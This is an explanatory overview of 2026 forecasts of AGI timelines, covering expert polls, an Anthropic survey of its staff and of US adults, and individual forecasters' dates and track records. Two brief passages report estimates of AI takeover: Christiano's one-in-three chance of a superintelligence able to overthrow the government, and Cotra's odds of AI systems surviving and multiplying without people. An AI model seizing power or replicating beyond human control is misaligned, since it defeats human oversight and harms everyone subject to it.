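The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Its standard for AGI was that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

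The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. With the 20% chance of no AGI this century included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

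In August, Anthropic surveyed US adults and its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff and reports that the two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now.

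PyTorchKR reports that the researchers attribute the gap mainly to the two groups' different experience of AI. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. The staff may know more because they see models before release. They also do the kind of work AI does best, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company.

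In mid-November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel was struck by how quickly AI had learned to solve well-defined problems in mathematics, and he thinks this skill is even more valuable in AI research. He argues that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method improves its models. He is persuasive about these motives but understates how hard it is to check whether a method works, because some methods show their value only in large and expensive training runs.

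*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, April to May | Better than most top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
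| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo, first quarter | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coders | Median mid-2028 |
| US adults, August | Able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it |
| Anthropic's staff, August | The same | 91% expect it |
| Patel, November | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
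| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil, November | Better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. An AI company could replace its programmers long before AI outperforms lawyers, teachers and managers. A Nobel-level discovery requires great depth in one field, but the institute's definition of AGI requires breadth, so a single occupation that AI hasn't mastered is enough to delay it. The definition also sets a price limit and requires a panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which the panel might do only some time afterwards.

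Cotra's forecasts from January show how one person's answers change with the definition used. For the end of 2026, Planned Obsolescence gives a 10% chance that AI can do nearly all AI research, 5% that it beats the leading human expert in every field, and 2.5% that AI systems could survive and multiply without people. Definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, because Patel and the institute's experts describe fairly similar levels of ability but give dates about 20 years apart. Patel's forecast relies on AI speeding up research, and he wrote after the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, while the institute's panel answered before them.

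None of these polls included a question about whether computing power is the cause. A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer, with 76% of its 475 respondents saying that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the best evidence that most researchers doubted the simple form of the old argument. However, respondents could read "current approaches" in different ways. Someone who thinks larger pretraining runs are not enough may still expect a great deal from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which also use a lot of computing power. The survey also came before most of the progress on open mathematical problems and unfamiliar games.

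### Whether past forecasts were too fast or too slow

Some forecasts made from computing power have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In the 1970s Moravec was too optimistic by decades because he assumed that somebody would pay to build the machines. Since 2020, forecasts of spending and chip prices have been fairly accurate, and most of the large errors have come from underestimating how quickly methods improve.

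The year 2025 was a partial exception. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's forecasts, registered in December 2024, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue rate would reach $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion, although the starting figure she was given may have been too low.

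Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In January, Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the best score was already about 174 in November. Her forecast of $110 billion in combined annual revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also looks too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by late summer.

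Forecasters have tended to change their dates together in response to recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several dates for AGI. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier, but in 2025 only one did. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. If the forecasts had already taken full account of the evidence, nobody could have predicted the direction of the next change. The reversal in 2025 is a reason not to assume that the next change will also be towards earlier dates.

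Scoring forecasts before their deadline also introduces a bias. A forecast that something will happen by December can prove too slow in May, if it has already happened, but it can't prove too fast until December has passed. Scores from the middle of a year therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they were. Forecast dates for AGI can't be scored yet. Cotra's original median of the early 2050s has not been proved wrong, although one of its main inputs has.

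The errors also differ by field. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, even optimistic forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came nine years sooner than forecasters had expected a week before. As of August, no AI had planned a wedding or made a film fit for a festival, much as Cotra had predicted. A forecaster who made every date earlier by the size of the error in mathematics would probably expect AI to do these things too soon.
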